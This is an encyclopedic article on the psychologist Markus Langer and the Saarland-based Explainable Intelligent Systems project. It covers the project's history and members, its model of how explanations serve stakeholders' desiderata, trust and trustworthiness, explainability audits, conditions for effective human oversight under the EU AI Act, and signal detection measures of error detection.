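# Markus Langer and the Explainable Intelligent Systems project

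## The project, its members and Langer's place in it

Markus Langer is a work and organizational psychologist at the University of Freiburg who studies how people use, judge and supervise artificial intelligence. From 2019 to 2024 he was part of Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project that brought together psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers around Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, paid for the project. On their website, the members say they study how explainability helps AI systems meet society's demands, including responsible decision-making and trustworthiness. They had in mind uses ranging from film recommendations to hiring, medical treatment and self-driving cars.

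Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who deal with them. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the group's model of explanation, uses the term in roughly this sense. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a working definition of human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It is especially likely when a system is usually right, because a person who has found nothing wrong for weeks has good reason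 to attend to something else.

EIS began as a project on explanation. By the time it ended, Langer and several other members were writing about oversight.

### From a lecture to a grant

The project grew out of teaching. Holger Hermanns, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, was helping to prepare a large research proposal when he learned, very late, that one of its main applications would be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". He could not tell whether this meant clearing debris or fighting in orbit, and he began asking colleagues what they thought. This led to a lecture called "Ethics for Nerds". Hermanns gave this account to Christine Prußky for an article about the lecture, also titled *Ethics for Nerds*.

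Hermanns built the lecture with Kevin Baum, who had trained in both computer science and philosophy, and Sarah Sterz, who had moved from one to the other. They first taught it in 2016. The computer scientists designed the programming tasks, and the philosophers, especially Baum, contributed the moral philosophy and argumentation theory. The course was an elective, which Hermanns thought might explain its popularity. Professors paid for it from their own chairs' funds. Computer science students started writing theses with the philosophers, and philosophy students with the computer scientists.

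In Saarland University's announcement *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, Baum said the teachers had noticed that many of the things people demand of AI seemed to depend on being able to understand it. They then asked why understanding should serve those demands, to what extent it does, and whether the methods that XAI researchers produce can do so at all. Answering these questions took more than the two disciplines in the lecture hall, because it takes experiments with people to find out whether an explanation changes what a loan officer understands, or how readily she overrules a bad recommendation.

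The Volkswagen Foundation funded EIS in two stages. Its database entry *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* lists a planning grant of €149,900 for 1 April to 31 December 2019. Saarland University dates the foundation's support from February of that year, and Hermanns's group, on the university's page *EIS -- Explainable Intelligent Systems*, dates the project's start to March. The full grant ran from 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024. Saarland University announced it as about €1.5 million over three years, while the Volkswagen Foundation records €1,859,990. The foundation's figure is probably closer to what EIS received, because its entry describes a finished project and the university's figure dates from the award. EIS was one of eight research alliances that shared about €12 million under the foundation's programme on AI and society, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project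 on AI Decisions*.

In 2019, before the larger sum arrived, the members took a joint panel on the trustworthiness of "artificial experts" to conferences in Rome, Bochum and Athens. The project lists the panel's four papers, and their titles give a fair idea of how the group divided the problem. Baum, Hermanns and the philosopher and computer scientist Timo Speith discussed why explainability matters morally. Felix Bräuer, Eva Schmidt and Ulla Wessels argued that reasonable trust requires "rationalizing" explanations, which give reasons. Lena Kästner, Daniel Oster and Andreas Sesing asked what kind of explanation an artificial expert should provide. Langer, Tina Feldkamp and his regular co-author Cornelius König examined how the kind of explanation affects people's reactions.

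The 2021 paper by Langer and colleagues, the group's main theoretical statement, also belongs to this early period. All eight authors were EIS members. The preprint, already accepted by a journal, dates from February 2021, more than two months before the start of the full grant, which provided most of the project's money.

### The members

Kästner, a philosopher of mind and science with a background in cognitive science and neuroscience, led the project. She was a junior professor at Saarland University when the full grant began. The University of Bayreuth appointed her in 2022 and joined Saarland University and TU Dortmund in hosting EIS. The table is based on the project's team page and leaves out student assistants.

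| Discipline | Principal investigators | Other researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | Lena Kästner (project lead), Eva Schmidt, Ulla Wessels | Astrid Schomäcker (postdoctoral researcher and coordinator); doctoral students Sara Mann, Barney Crook, Thorsten Helfer and the late Daniel Oster |
| Philosophy and computer science | | Timo Speith (postdoctoral researcher); Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz (associated researchers) |
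| Computer science | Holger Hermanns | Hanwei Zhang (postdoctoral researcher) |
| Law | Georg Borges | Andreas Sesing and Afolabi Adekemi (postdoctoral researchers); Bernd Scholl |
| Psychology | Markus Langer | Doctoral students Veronika Lazar, Tim Hunsicker and Felix Kares |

Langer supervised the psychology strand. His doctoral students worked on trust in AI, the effects of explanations and how people react to automated decisions in areas such as hiring and medicine. Baum, Speith and Sterz had trained in both philosophy and computer science and could connect the two fields. Nobody on the team had a similar role for psychology, so its connection with the rest of EIS probably depended mostly on Langer and the papers he wrote with the others.

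Formal titles don't reliably show who mattered for those papers. Baum was only an associated researcher, but he and Langer co-authored at least ten papers between 2019 and 2026. One of the earliest, "Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement", treats explainability as a quality that engineers should specify for a system, as they do security or usability. On its news page, Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) cautiously called the paper "EIS-influenced"; two of its authors were from outside the team.

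### What Langer brought with him

Langer's interest in people and AI predates EIS. *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, his interview with Barbara Steffen, traces his interest in AI to his master's thesis on hiring and personnel selection. The paper cited for the thesis, on virtual training for job interviews, came out in 2016, three years before the planning grant. He was intrigued by how people react to AI when the stakes are high and how they use such systems in making their own decisions.

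The University of Freiburg's page *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer* lists his research topics as a doctoral student at Saarland University, from 2015 to 2018, as new technology in personnel management, personnel selection and "social sensing". It lists explainable AI (XAI) only among the topics of his postdoctoral work there, from July 2018 to January 2023. In September 2019, a few months into the planning grant, he, König and Kästner presented XAI to German work psychologists as a new topic for their field. This timing is consistent with the project having led him to study explainability, but it doesn't prove that it did, and his postdoctoral post began before the grant.

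Langer also had influences outside the project. He spent the winter of 2019–20 as a visiting scholar at the University of Minnesota, working on algorithmic decision-making and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 2021 he and Richard Landers, a researcher at Minnesota, published a review of how people respond to automated decisions at work. Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) announced the review in its research news, and its publication list includes Langer's 2019 studies of highly automated job interviews, which continued his earlier work. An EIS listing is therefore weak evidence that a paper came out of the project.

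When the full grant began, Langer was the only one of the six principal investigators without a professorship. He became an assistant professor in Marburg in January 2023, a professor in Göttingen that October and head of work and organizational psychology in Freiburg in February 2024. He worked outside Saarbrücken for roughly the last sixteen months of EIS.

### The cooperation after EIS

The collaboration continued after his moves and the end of the grant, partly because it had a second source of money. Saarland University and TU Dresden jointly run a research centre, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems", known as CPEC or by its grant code TRR 248. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds it, and Hermanns is its spokesperson. "Perspicuous" means that people can understand what the software does. EIS cooperated closely with the centre, and the two shared some members and research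 topics.

Langer and colleagues acknowledged both EIS and TRR 248 in the funding notes of their 2021 paper on explanation, as did Sterz and colleagues in their 2024 paper on when oversight is effective, so neither paper can be credited to EIS alone. Baum, Hermanns and Langer worked on both papers. Kästner and Schmidt, the two philosophy professors on the first, did not work on the second. The lawyer on the 2021 paper was Sesing, from the EIS team in Saarbrücken. The lawyers on the 2024 paper were Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Philip Meinel of TU Dresden, the other half of CPEC.

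Since 2023 Langer has also headed A6, a project within CPEC, with Isabel Valera of Saarland University. They start from counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Such an explanation can be true but useless if, for example, it tells a loan applicant that she would have been approved had she been ten years younger, since she can't change her age. According to the DFG's *Contextualised Actionable Explications*, the researchers want explanations that fit the context and name reasons a person can feasibly act on. They are developing the mathematics for machine-learning systems and running studies to test whether different stakeholders find the results useful. The researchers Perspicuous Computing lists for *A6* include Hunsicker and Kares, both doctoral students in EIS, and Nadine Schlicker, who gave a talk with Langer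 and König at the 2019 EIS workshop.

Some of the ties lay outside both grants. *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) lists a shared affiliation with Algoright e.V., a registered association to which Speith also belonged. The work continued after May 2024. In 2025 Langer, Raimund Dachselt of TU Dresden and three others organised a seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and published their report as *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors included Baum and Zhang, turned the discussions into a general framework. Later that year *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), with Langer as third author, addressed how a person can oversee AI agents that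 act too often for anyone to check each step. It proposes that the person set rules and limits before the agent starts and revise them afterwards.

All this shows that the working relationships lasted. It is harder to say how much EIS helped sustain them, because CPEC was running throughout and Hermanns was central to both.

### Why he works across disciplines

Langer, then a professor in Göttingen, explained his reasons in the interview with Steffen at AISoLA, a conference that brings these disciplines together. He said that developers who ignore the law may build something that never reaches the market, and that if they ignore psychology, people may not accept or use the product. Those who leave out the technical side "might regulate something that will never exist", and research without philosophy may lack ethical grounding. He added that no single perspective should dominate, because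 the others are then overlooked.

Langer gave these as warnings and cited no projects that had failed in these ways. As an example of one field learning from another, he said that the European Union consults experts on problems such as automation bias and works their advice into its rules. However, Sterz and colleagues, including Langer, object that the AI Act's provision on automation bias seems out of place among more technical requirements, and that it picks out one bias when exhaustion, lack of motivation and many other biases also matter.

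When Langer received the International Union of Psychological Science's 2024 award for young researchers in applied psychology, he recalled that people had often told him early on that he couldn't build a career on interdisciplinary AI research because it was not really "psychological". The Deutsche Gesellschaft für Psychologie reports in *International bedeutendste Auszeichnung im Bereich Nachwuchswissenschaftler Psychologie* (2024) that he took the prize as a sign that such research was now accepted in psychology.

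Steffen also asked him which research question he most wanted addressed. He chose the question of what understanding consists of, how much of it is enough, how to bring it about and how to measure it. He was not sure the law should use the concept at all while it remained so elusive.

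## How explanations are supposed to help people

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum, Langer and three colleagues noted that people who demand explainability often leave unclear what they are asking for. They therefore looked at how engineers could find out what a client needs, write it into a specification and check that the finished system provides it, using an imaginary hiring system as an example. Their long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying software as explainable.

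Two of the six, Bohlender and Köhl (2019), had argued earlier that year that an explanation always concerns some aspect of a system and is meant for some group of people. A diagram of a network's weights might explain a ranking to a developer but mean nothing to a rejected applicant. So nobody can check the requirement "the system must be explainable" until someone specifies what the system should explain and to whom.

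In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) preferred to class explainability as something a system has to do rather than a quality it has to have. Both views have some merit, since a button that displays reasons is a function, while a manager's ability to follow those reasons depends on their quality. Engineers need to know what the explanations are for under either view.

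### From information to satisfied demands

In the 2021 paper *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, joint first authors Langer, Oster and Speith and their colleagues hold that explanations exist to satisfy desiderata, their term for people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system. They adapted five classes of stakeholder from earlier work and discussed two desiderata for each.

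| Stakeholder class | In a hiring case | Desiderata discussed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | The manager who reads the system's ranking | Usability, well-calibrated trust |
| Developers | The engineers who build the system | Verification, performance |
| Affected parties | The applicants | Fairness, morality |
| Deployers | The company that brings the system into use | Acceptance, legal compliance |
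| Regulators | Those who set legal and ethical norms | Trustworthiness, accountability |

One person can belong to several classes. The full list of 29 desiderata comes from more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present XAI as indispensable for satisfying them. Most of these publications asserted the benefit without testing it. A minority did test it, and some of their results were mixed or inconclusive. Where a publication didn't say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense. The list therefore records what researchers thought people wanted, and Langer and colleagues called for studies to find out whether those researchers were right.

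The model is a chain that starts with an explainability approach, which is any method or procedure that gives people information meant to help them understand a system. Some approaches make the system readable from the outset, for example by building it as a short decision tree. Others are applied to an existing opaque system to find out what drove its outputs. An approach may cover a single output or the system's behaviour as a whole. It can also include a person, as when a developer explains a system to a regulator. The developer has to understand the system first, so the first step of the regulator's chain contains a whole chain for the developer.

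The approach provides explanatory information, such as a list of influential factors or a statement of what would have led to a different result. People engage with this information and, ideally, understand the system better. Their understanding affects how far their desiderata are satisfied. If the result is disappointing, researchers can adjust or replace the approach. Hoffman and colleagues had proposed a related model in 2018 that focused on user performance. Langer and colleagues applied the idea to desiderata in general and insisted that explanations work through understanding, which others had treated as one useful outcome among many.

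Context affects the last two links. Under time pressure, people may understand less from the same information, and technical detail that helps an expert developer can confuse a novice. Even when people understand, the effect depends on the stakes and on whether they got the outcome they hoped for. Langer and colleagues cite Kizilcec's finding that explanations affected perceived fairness only when an outcome had violated people's expectations.

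Langer and his colleagues also distinguish two facets of satisfying a desideratum. For fairness, the substantial facet is that the system is in fact fair, and the epistemic facet is that a particular person can tell whether it is. (A related idea, epistemic access, later became part of the group's account of oversight.) Explanations can contribute to the epistemic facet of every desideratum, but they don't always help with the substantial one. Explaining a discriminatory system, for example, doesn't make it fair, and someone still has to repair it. An explanation can serve both facets of autonomy, because a user who understands a recommendation can decide more autonomously what to do with it. With trust, the two facets can move in opposite directions. A user who learns where a system fails can better judge how far to trust it, and may trust it less as a result.

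### An invented hiring case

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a system to rank 400 applicants for ten trainee posts. Ines, the hiring manager, wants to know whether the ranking is fair to women. The company gives her a tool, the explainability approach in this example, that shows which items in an application raised or lowered its score. The tool provides explanatory information, such as a 12-point deduction for one applicant's two-year gap in employment. After several such cases, Ines understands the system well enough to see that it marks down career breaks and to predict correctly that the next applicant with a break will rank low.

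Ines also knows that more of the women than the men took time off to care for children, so she can tell that the ranking puts women at a disadvantage. The epistemic facet of fairness is satisfied for her, but the substantial facet isn't, because the system still deducts the points. She can overrule the system for a single applicant, but a developer has to change the scoring.

If Ines had noticed nothing, the model would help locate the fault. She may have had only five minutes for the whole list, which is a problem with the context. Or she may have understood each deduction but missed the pattern, because explanations of single scores don't compare groups. She would then need different information, or a different tool if this one can't produce it.

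Now suppose a regulator requires the company to tell applicants how the system scores them. Doing so would satisfy the regulator and keep the company within the law, but it could also work against the company's other interests. Applicants who learn that certain phrases earn points will add them to their CVs, making the ranking a worse guide to who can do the job. Applicants may also accept the system less once they know more about it, as participants did in one of Langer's hiring experiments.

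The model can be used to identify this conflict but not to resolve it. Langer and colleagues recommend examining all stakeholders' desiderata case by case, with lawyers and philosophers helping to judge which trade-offs are justified. Some demands may have no justification. Langer and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants an autonomous car to favour the driver's own survival in an accident.

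### Measuring understanding

Computer scientists can check the first link in Ines's case without her, by testing whether the tool reports the factors that drove the score. Whether the ranking is fair depends on statistics and on a moral or legal standard of fairness. But it takes a study with people to find out whether the information helped Ines understand the system, and whether that understanding enabled her to recognise the unfairness. Those two links require psychological measurement, as do desiderata such as trust and acceptance, which are states of mind.

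Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sorted evaluation methods by the part of the chain they examine. Some methods examine the information, for instance by testing how faithfully it describes the system's decision process or asking people how satisfied they are with it, but neither result shows that anyone understood the system.

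Methods that assess understanding also have problems. Researchers sometimes use a model's size as a proxy, but this is unreliable because some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Asking people whether they have understood is not much more reliable, since some are confident until a follow-up question shows that they were wrong. It is better to ask them which factors most influence the system's outputs, or to have them predict those outputs.

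Other researchers measure the desiderata directly, such as trust or how well a person and a system perform together. This shows whether an explanation achieved its purpose, but often not why. An explanation could raise trust by making an output look justified, without improving anyone's understanding. Speith and Langer note that such studies rest on an implicit and rarely tested assumption that understanding produces the effect. They recommend measuring information, understanding and desiderata together, which follows directly from the model but would make many studies considerably more expensive.

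This leaves the question of how much understanding is enough. The draft of the EU's AI Act appealed to "sufficient understanding", and Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, objected that what suffices varies with the person, the purpose and the part of the system in question. With Langer as a co-author, they proposed to describe understanding through six groups of abilities:

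- recognising what an output refers to;
- assessing whether it is adequate;
- predicting what the system will do;
- intervening to change the result;
- explaining how the result came about;
- designing such a system.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though the order isn't strict, and an explanation needn't provide the most demanding one. In the paper's hiring example, April, a rejected applicant, wants to know whether the system treated her unfairly, so she needs to be able to assess what led to her rejection, in particular whether protected attributes such as gender played a part. Sam, an external auditor, has to judge the system as a whole, so he must be able to assess its statistical behaviour and reliably predict that it will stay fair. A developer who wants to repair an unfair system needs the ability to intervene.

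The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that research on the ethics of opaque algorithms could do without contested notions like understanding and should address the desiderata directly. Speith and colleagues replied that different desiderata often require the same abilities, so work on one can help with another. They added that without a separate account of understanding, nobody can say what an explanation contributed. The reply is convincing about diagnosis. A company that finds its ranking unfair can simply fix it, but to learn why Ines missed the problem, it has to find out what she was able to do. The six groups also give researchers something to test, and Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure. They don't say how well April or Sam would have to perform, and they leave finding the best experimental tasks to future research.

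### Trust and trustworthiness

Many researchers have justified work on explanations by saying that explanations create trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected many such statements and compared them with experimental results. Some studies had found that explanations increase trust, while others had found no effect or a decrease. Langer and his coauthors thought this unsurprising. A person who already trusts a system completely can't trust it more, and an explanation may reveal a fault or be too technical to help the person judge the system.

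They advised engineers to aim first for trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. They defined a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does, if she came to believe it. They left "works properly" deliberately vague, but it covers more than the written specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

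Trust and trustworthiness can come apart in both directions. A judge may put great trust in a system for assessing defendants that is in fact racist. An elderly person may distrust a navigation system despite knowing that it is reliable. Ideally a system is trustworthy and people trust it, but Kästner and colleagues gave three reasons for putting trustworthiness first:

- Designers have far more control over how a system works than over advertising, users' earlier experiences or the opinions of their friends.
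- A racist system in court is more likely to do wrong than a trustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it.
- People who were persuaded to trust a bad system will be disappointed when it fails, whereas a good system may earn trust over time.

Explanations matter to the second half of the definition because they can give a person good reason to believe that a system works. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to her friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it. Kästner and colleagues say this point is about justification and is therefore not empirical. That only partly protects their argument from the disappointing trust experiments, because an explanation gives the oncologist justification only if she understands it, and whether she does is an empirical question.

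Langer later turned to how people judge trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), with Langer as last author, distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives. It also distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to the system, from trusting behaviour. For example, Ines might not trust a ranking but follow it because she is short of time.

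Their trustworthiness assessment model borrows from psychological research on how people judge one another. We can't directly observe how extraverted a stranger is, so we go by cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. People judge AI systems by cues too, and an explanation can be one of them. The accuracy of the judgement depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether the person notices them and uses them correctly. If Ines never opens the screen that shows an explanation, even an excellent one won't improve her judgement.

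People also rely on one another's judgements of a system. A certification body assesses the system and issues a label, the company relies on the label, and Ines relies on the company's choice. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake by the certifier can affect people who never examined the system.

The model also includes people's individual standards. In Langer's example, one person may call a system trustworthy only if it is right 95% of the time, while another is content with 85%. The two can have the same correct information about a system and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy. This complicates the advice to engineer for trustworthiness, since engineers also have to ask whose standard they should meet.

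### Auditing explanations

An audit is one way to produce a cue that others can rely on. In their 2021 proposal for explainability audits, Langer and colleagues returned to the earlier hope for certification and argued that no single discipline could do the checking. In the supermarket's case, a technical auditor would ask whether the tool describes the system's decision process accurately. A psychologist would ask whether the tool helps Ines understand the system, suits her task and is easy to use. The psychologist would also check whether the explanations are honest, because a company can design them to nudge people towards a decision instead of informing them.

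The legal questions depend partly on whether Ines checks the automated decisions herself. The EU's data protection law has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, and as the authors read them, these rules no longer apply once a human checks a decision for correctness and plausibility. An ethical auditor would ask whether the explanations let rejected applicants detect discrimination and contest the result, and whether they make it possible to hold someone responsible for it.

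Langer and colleagues called these dimensions a rough description and left concrete procedures to future work. They set no pass marks, so an auditor could use the list to write a report on the supermarket's system but not to decide whether to certify it. Setting a pass mark for the psychological part would require deciding how much understanding is enough.

### Can the model be wrong?

The 2021 model as a whole is hard to refute, because an explanation that fails to help is no evidence against it. The fault may lie with the information, the person's understanding or the context, and Langer and colleagues say that nobody can anticipate every influence of context. The model also allows for a system that remains unfair after the person has understood it, since explanations needn't deliver the substantial facet. This flexibility suits a tool for planning research and finding faults, which is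 largely how they present the model.

Part of the chain may also be true by definition, in which case no experiment could disprove it. The epistemic facet of fairness is being able to tell whether a system is fair, and on the abilities account, this ability is itself a form of understanding. Speith and colleagues say that gaining the right abilities is enough for April and Sam to satisfy the epistemic facet.

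The claim that explanations affect trust, acceptance or performance through understanding is different, because it could turn out false. Researchers could give explanations to some managers but not others, test how well each group predicts the system's outputs, and measure how often each group corrects a bad ranking. If the managers who received explanations corrected bad rankings more often but predicted the outputs no better, that would count against the claim, provided prediction was the right ability to test. The researchers would have to choose the ability, and the score that counts as enough, before seeing the results. Otherwise they could say that the managers had understood in some other way, or not quite enough.

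Recent work has used parts of the model. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the five stakeholder classes with the roles in the AI Act for a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act mainly regulates providers and deployers and contains little about the needs of end-users, in this case the clinicians. The classes helped them find this gap, but the comparison didn't test whether explanations help the clinicians. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) addresses the link between information and understanding, and cites the paper on abilities.

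Langer and colleagues began in 2021 with the complaint that researchers build explanation methods mostly for developers and seldom evaluate them. That complaint is still current. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged and cites a review of 381 XAI papers, which found that only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in any depth.

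## What makes human oversight effective

Once Ines has noticed that the ranking marks down career breaks, explanations can do little more to help her. Applicants may still not benefit, because the software may not let her change a score, she may be too tired to concentrate, or her bonus may depend on filling the ten posts by Friday. In a 2024 paper partly funded by EIS, Sterz and colleagues tried to identify what a person needs besides understanding to supervise an AI system effectively.

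### Four conditions

They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, while granting that other definitions of effectiveness are possible. On their account, an oversight person is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives this power to someone supervising a factory robot. A broken one doesn't.
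- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation to see a risk and to know what would reduce it. A physician who has long experience of a disease, for example, is better placed to recognise a wrong diagnosis.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose this ability if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
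- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other conditions and use his position to overrule high rankings of applicants of colour.

Explanations serve epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from stop buttons to time pressure, and mark the conditions that each one usually affects. "System understandability", their heading for explainable AI, affects only epistemic access. This is a much smaller role than explanation had when the researchers started out. But fourteen of the sixteen factors affect epistemic access, so it can go wrong in more ways than any other condition. Training is the only factor marked for all four conditions. The marks are mostly reasoned judgements, and the team says some need considerable empirical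 research.

Some factors can both help and hinder oversight. A person who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report every time she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it. It may also help to withhold a system's score until people have formed their own view, because those who see the score first tend to notice the information that agrees with it.

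Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, which gives them the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist in admissions is responsible for the harm he does but is not an effective overseer. The person with the broken stop button is neither effective nor responsible for failing to stop the robot, so a company can't make her responsible just by giving her the job. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, including managers at the company that uses the system. The team warns against treating this moral formula as a legal definition.

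The knowledge requirement causes a problem if Ines never opens the explanations because she can't be bothered. She then lacks epistemic access, so the formula implies that she isn't responsible for the unfair rejections that follow. Most people would disagree. One could reply that she is responsible for her earlier decision not to look, since she knew what she was skipping. This seems right, but it means judging her by what she knew and could do earlier, not only at the moment of failure.

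### Testing the definition

"If and only if" means both that nobody can be effective without the four conditions and that anyone who meets them is effective. The first claim is probably too strong, and Sterz and colleagues introduce it with the word "usually". A lazy supervisor might reject every output that would take more than a minute to read. If those outputs happen to be the faulty ones, he reduces risk without intending to. Sterz and colleagues could answer that he does so only by luck, but then effectiveness depends on reliability as well as the result.

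The second claim is hard to refute because of the word "sufficient". On this account, a person has sufficient epistemic access if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. So whenever she fails, one can say that she lacked sufficient knowledge or power. Sterz and colleagues call this vagueness intentional and essential, because different settings require different degrees of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, use "effective" to mean effective enough for the context, and leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable for a definition meant to cover settings as different as robots and admissions. But the vagueness makes the conditions more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work, much like the group's 2021 model of explanation.

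Later work suggests a way to test the four conditions. At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Langer and Sterz gave a talk on what human oversight is. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues adopts the four conditions in its summary, although the talk's abstract lists only three because it combines causal power and self-control. In the framework that followed, Gaube and colleagues assess effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Langer was its second author and one of three corresponding authors. Researchers could first assess whether people meet the four conditions, then measure harm separately to see whether those who do prevent more of it.

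### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws in policies that rely on human oversight. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and makes it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape accountability for harm.

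Further evidence supports his view. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

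Sterz and colleagues accept much of this, and add that companies often introduce AI to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to supervise it. But they consider the evidence mixed. In some studies, operators did catch a system's errors. In others, joint decisions on certain tasks became more accurate when the system limited people's choice to a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set.

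Their main reply is that neither critics nor supporters can make much progress without saying what effective oversight is. This is fair but only partly answers the objection. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do so, and a definition doesn't provide that evidence. The four conditions can still help identify why oversight fails. If clinicians miss errors because they are exhausted, for example, better explanations are unlikely to help much.

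### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU has made oversight a legal requirement despite these doubts. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to suitable people. Sterz and colleagues compared both articles with their own conditions for effective oversight.

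| Condition | Closest requirements in the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Causal power | Being able to override the output or stop the system; having the necessary authority |
| Epistemic access | Understanding the system's capacities and limitations, monitoring it and interpreting its output; competence and training |
| Self-control | Being able to decide against using the output; staying aware of automation bias |
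| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent, though penalties encourage compliance |

The law covers most of what they ask for, but it addresses what the provider and deployer enable a person to do. Ines might have the training, the authority and a working override button, and still approve everything because she wants to go home. The comparison also showed that Article 14(4), which lists the abilities oversight persons need, mentions a system's output but not its input. To judge a score, Ines may need to know what the system counted as a gap in employment.

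High-risk systems don't have to comply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

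The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Sterz and colleagues had warned in 2024 that work on the standards was at an early stage and that Article 14 was too vague to guide it well. Courts will eventually have to decide what "effectively overseen" means, and the team hoped its definition would help them.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argued in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, by which they meant both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They studied error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

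The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily she calls an output wrong when the evidence is uncertain. Simple accuracy does not distinguish the two, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

To calculate them, researchers need the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she flags by mistake. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are:

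d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones give negative values. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means she needs fairly strong evidence before she flags an output, and a negative c means she flags readily.

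Suppose a system produces 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Ines flags 16 of the wrong outputs and 18 of the 180 correct ones. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22. The table shows what would happen if she were equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones but more or less willing to flag them.

| c (with d′ ≈ 2.12) | Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | Correct outputs flagged, of 180 | Outputs judged correctly |
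| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | about 19 | about 52 | 74% |
| 0.22 | 16 | 18 | 89% |
| 1 | about 10 | about 4 | 93% |

At c = 1 Ines catches only about half the errors and flags 2% of the correct outputs, yet her accuracy is the highest in the table. Someone who flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time, which is better than her actual 89%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when errors are rare.

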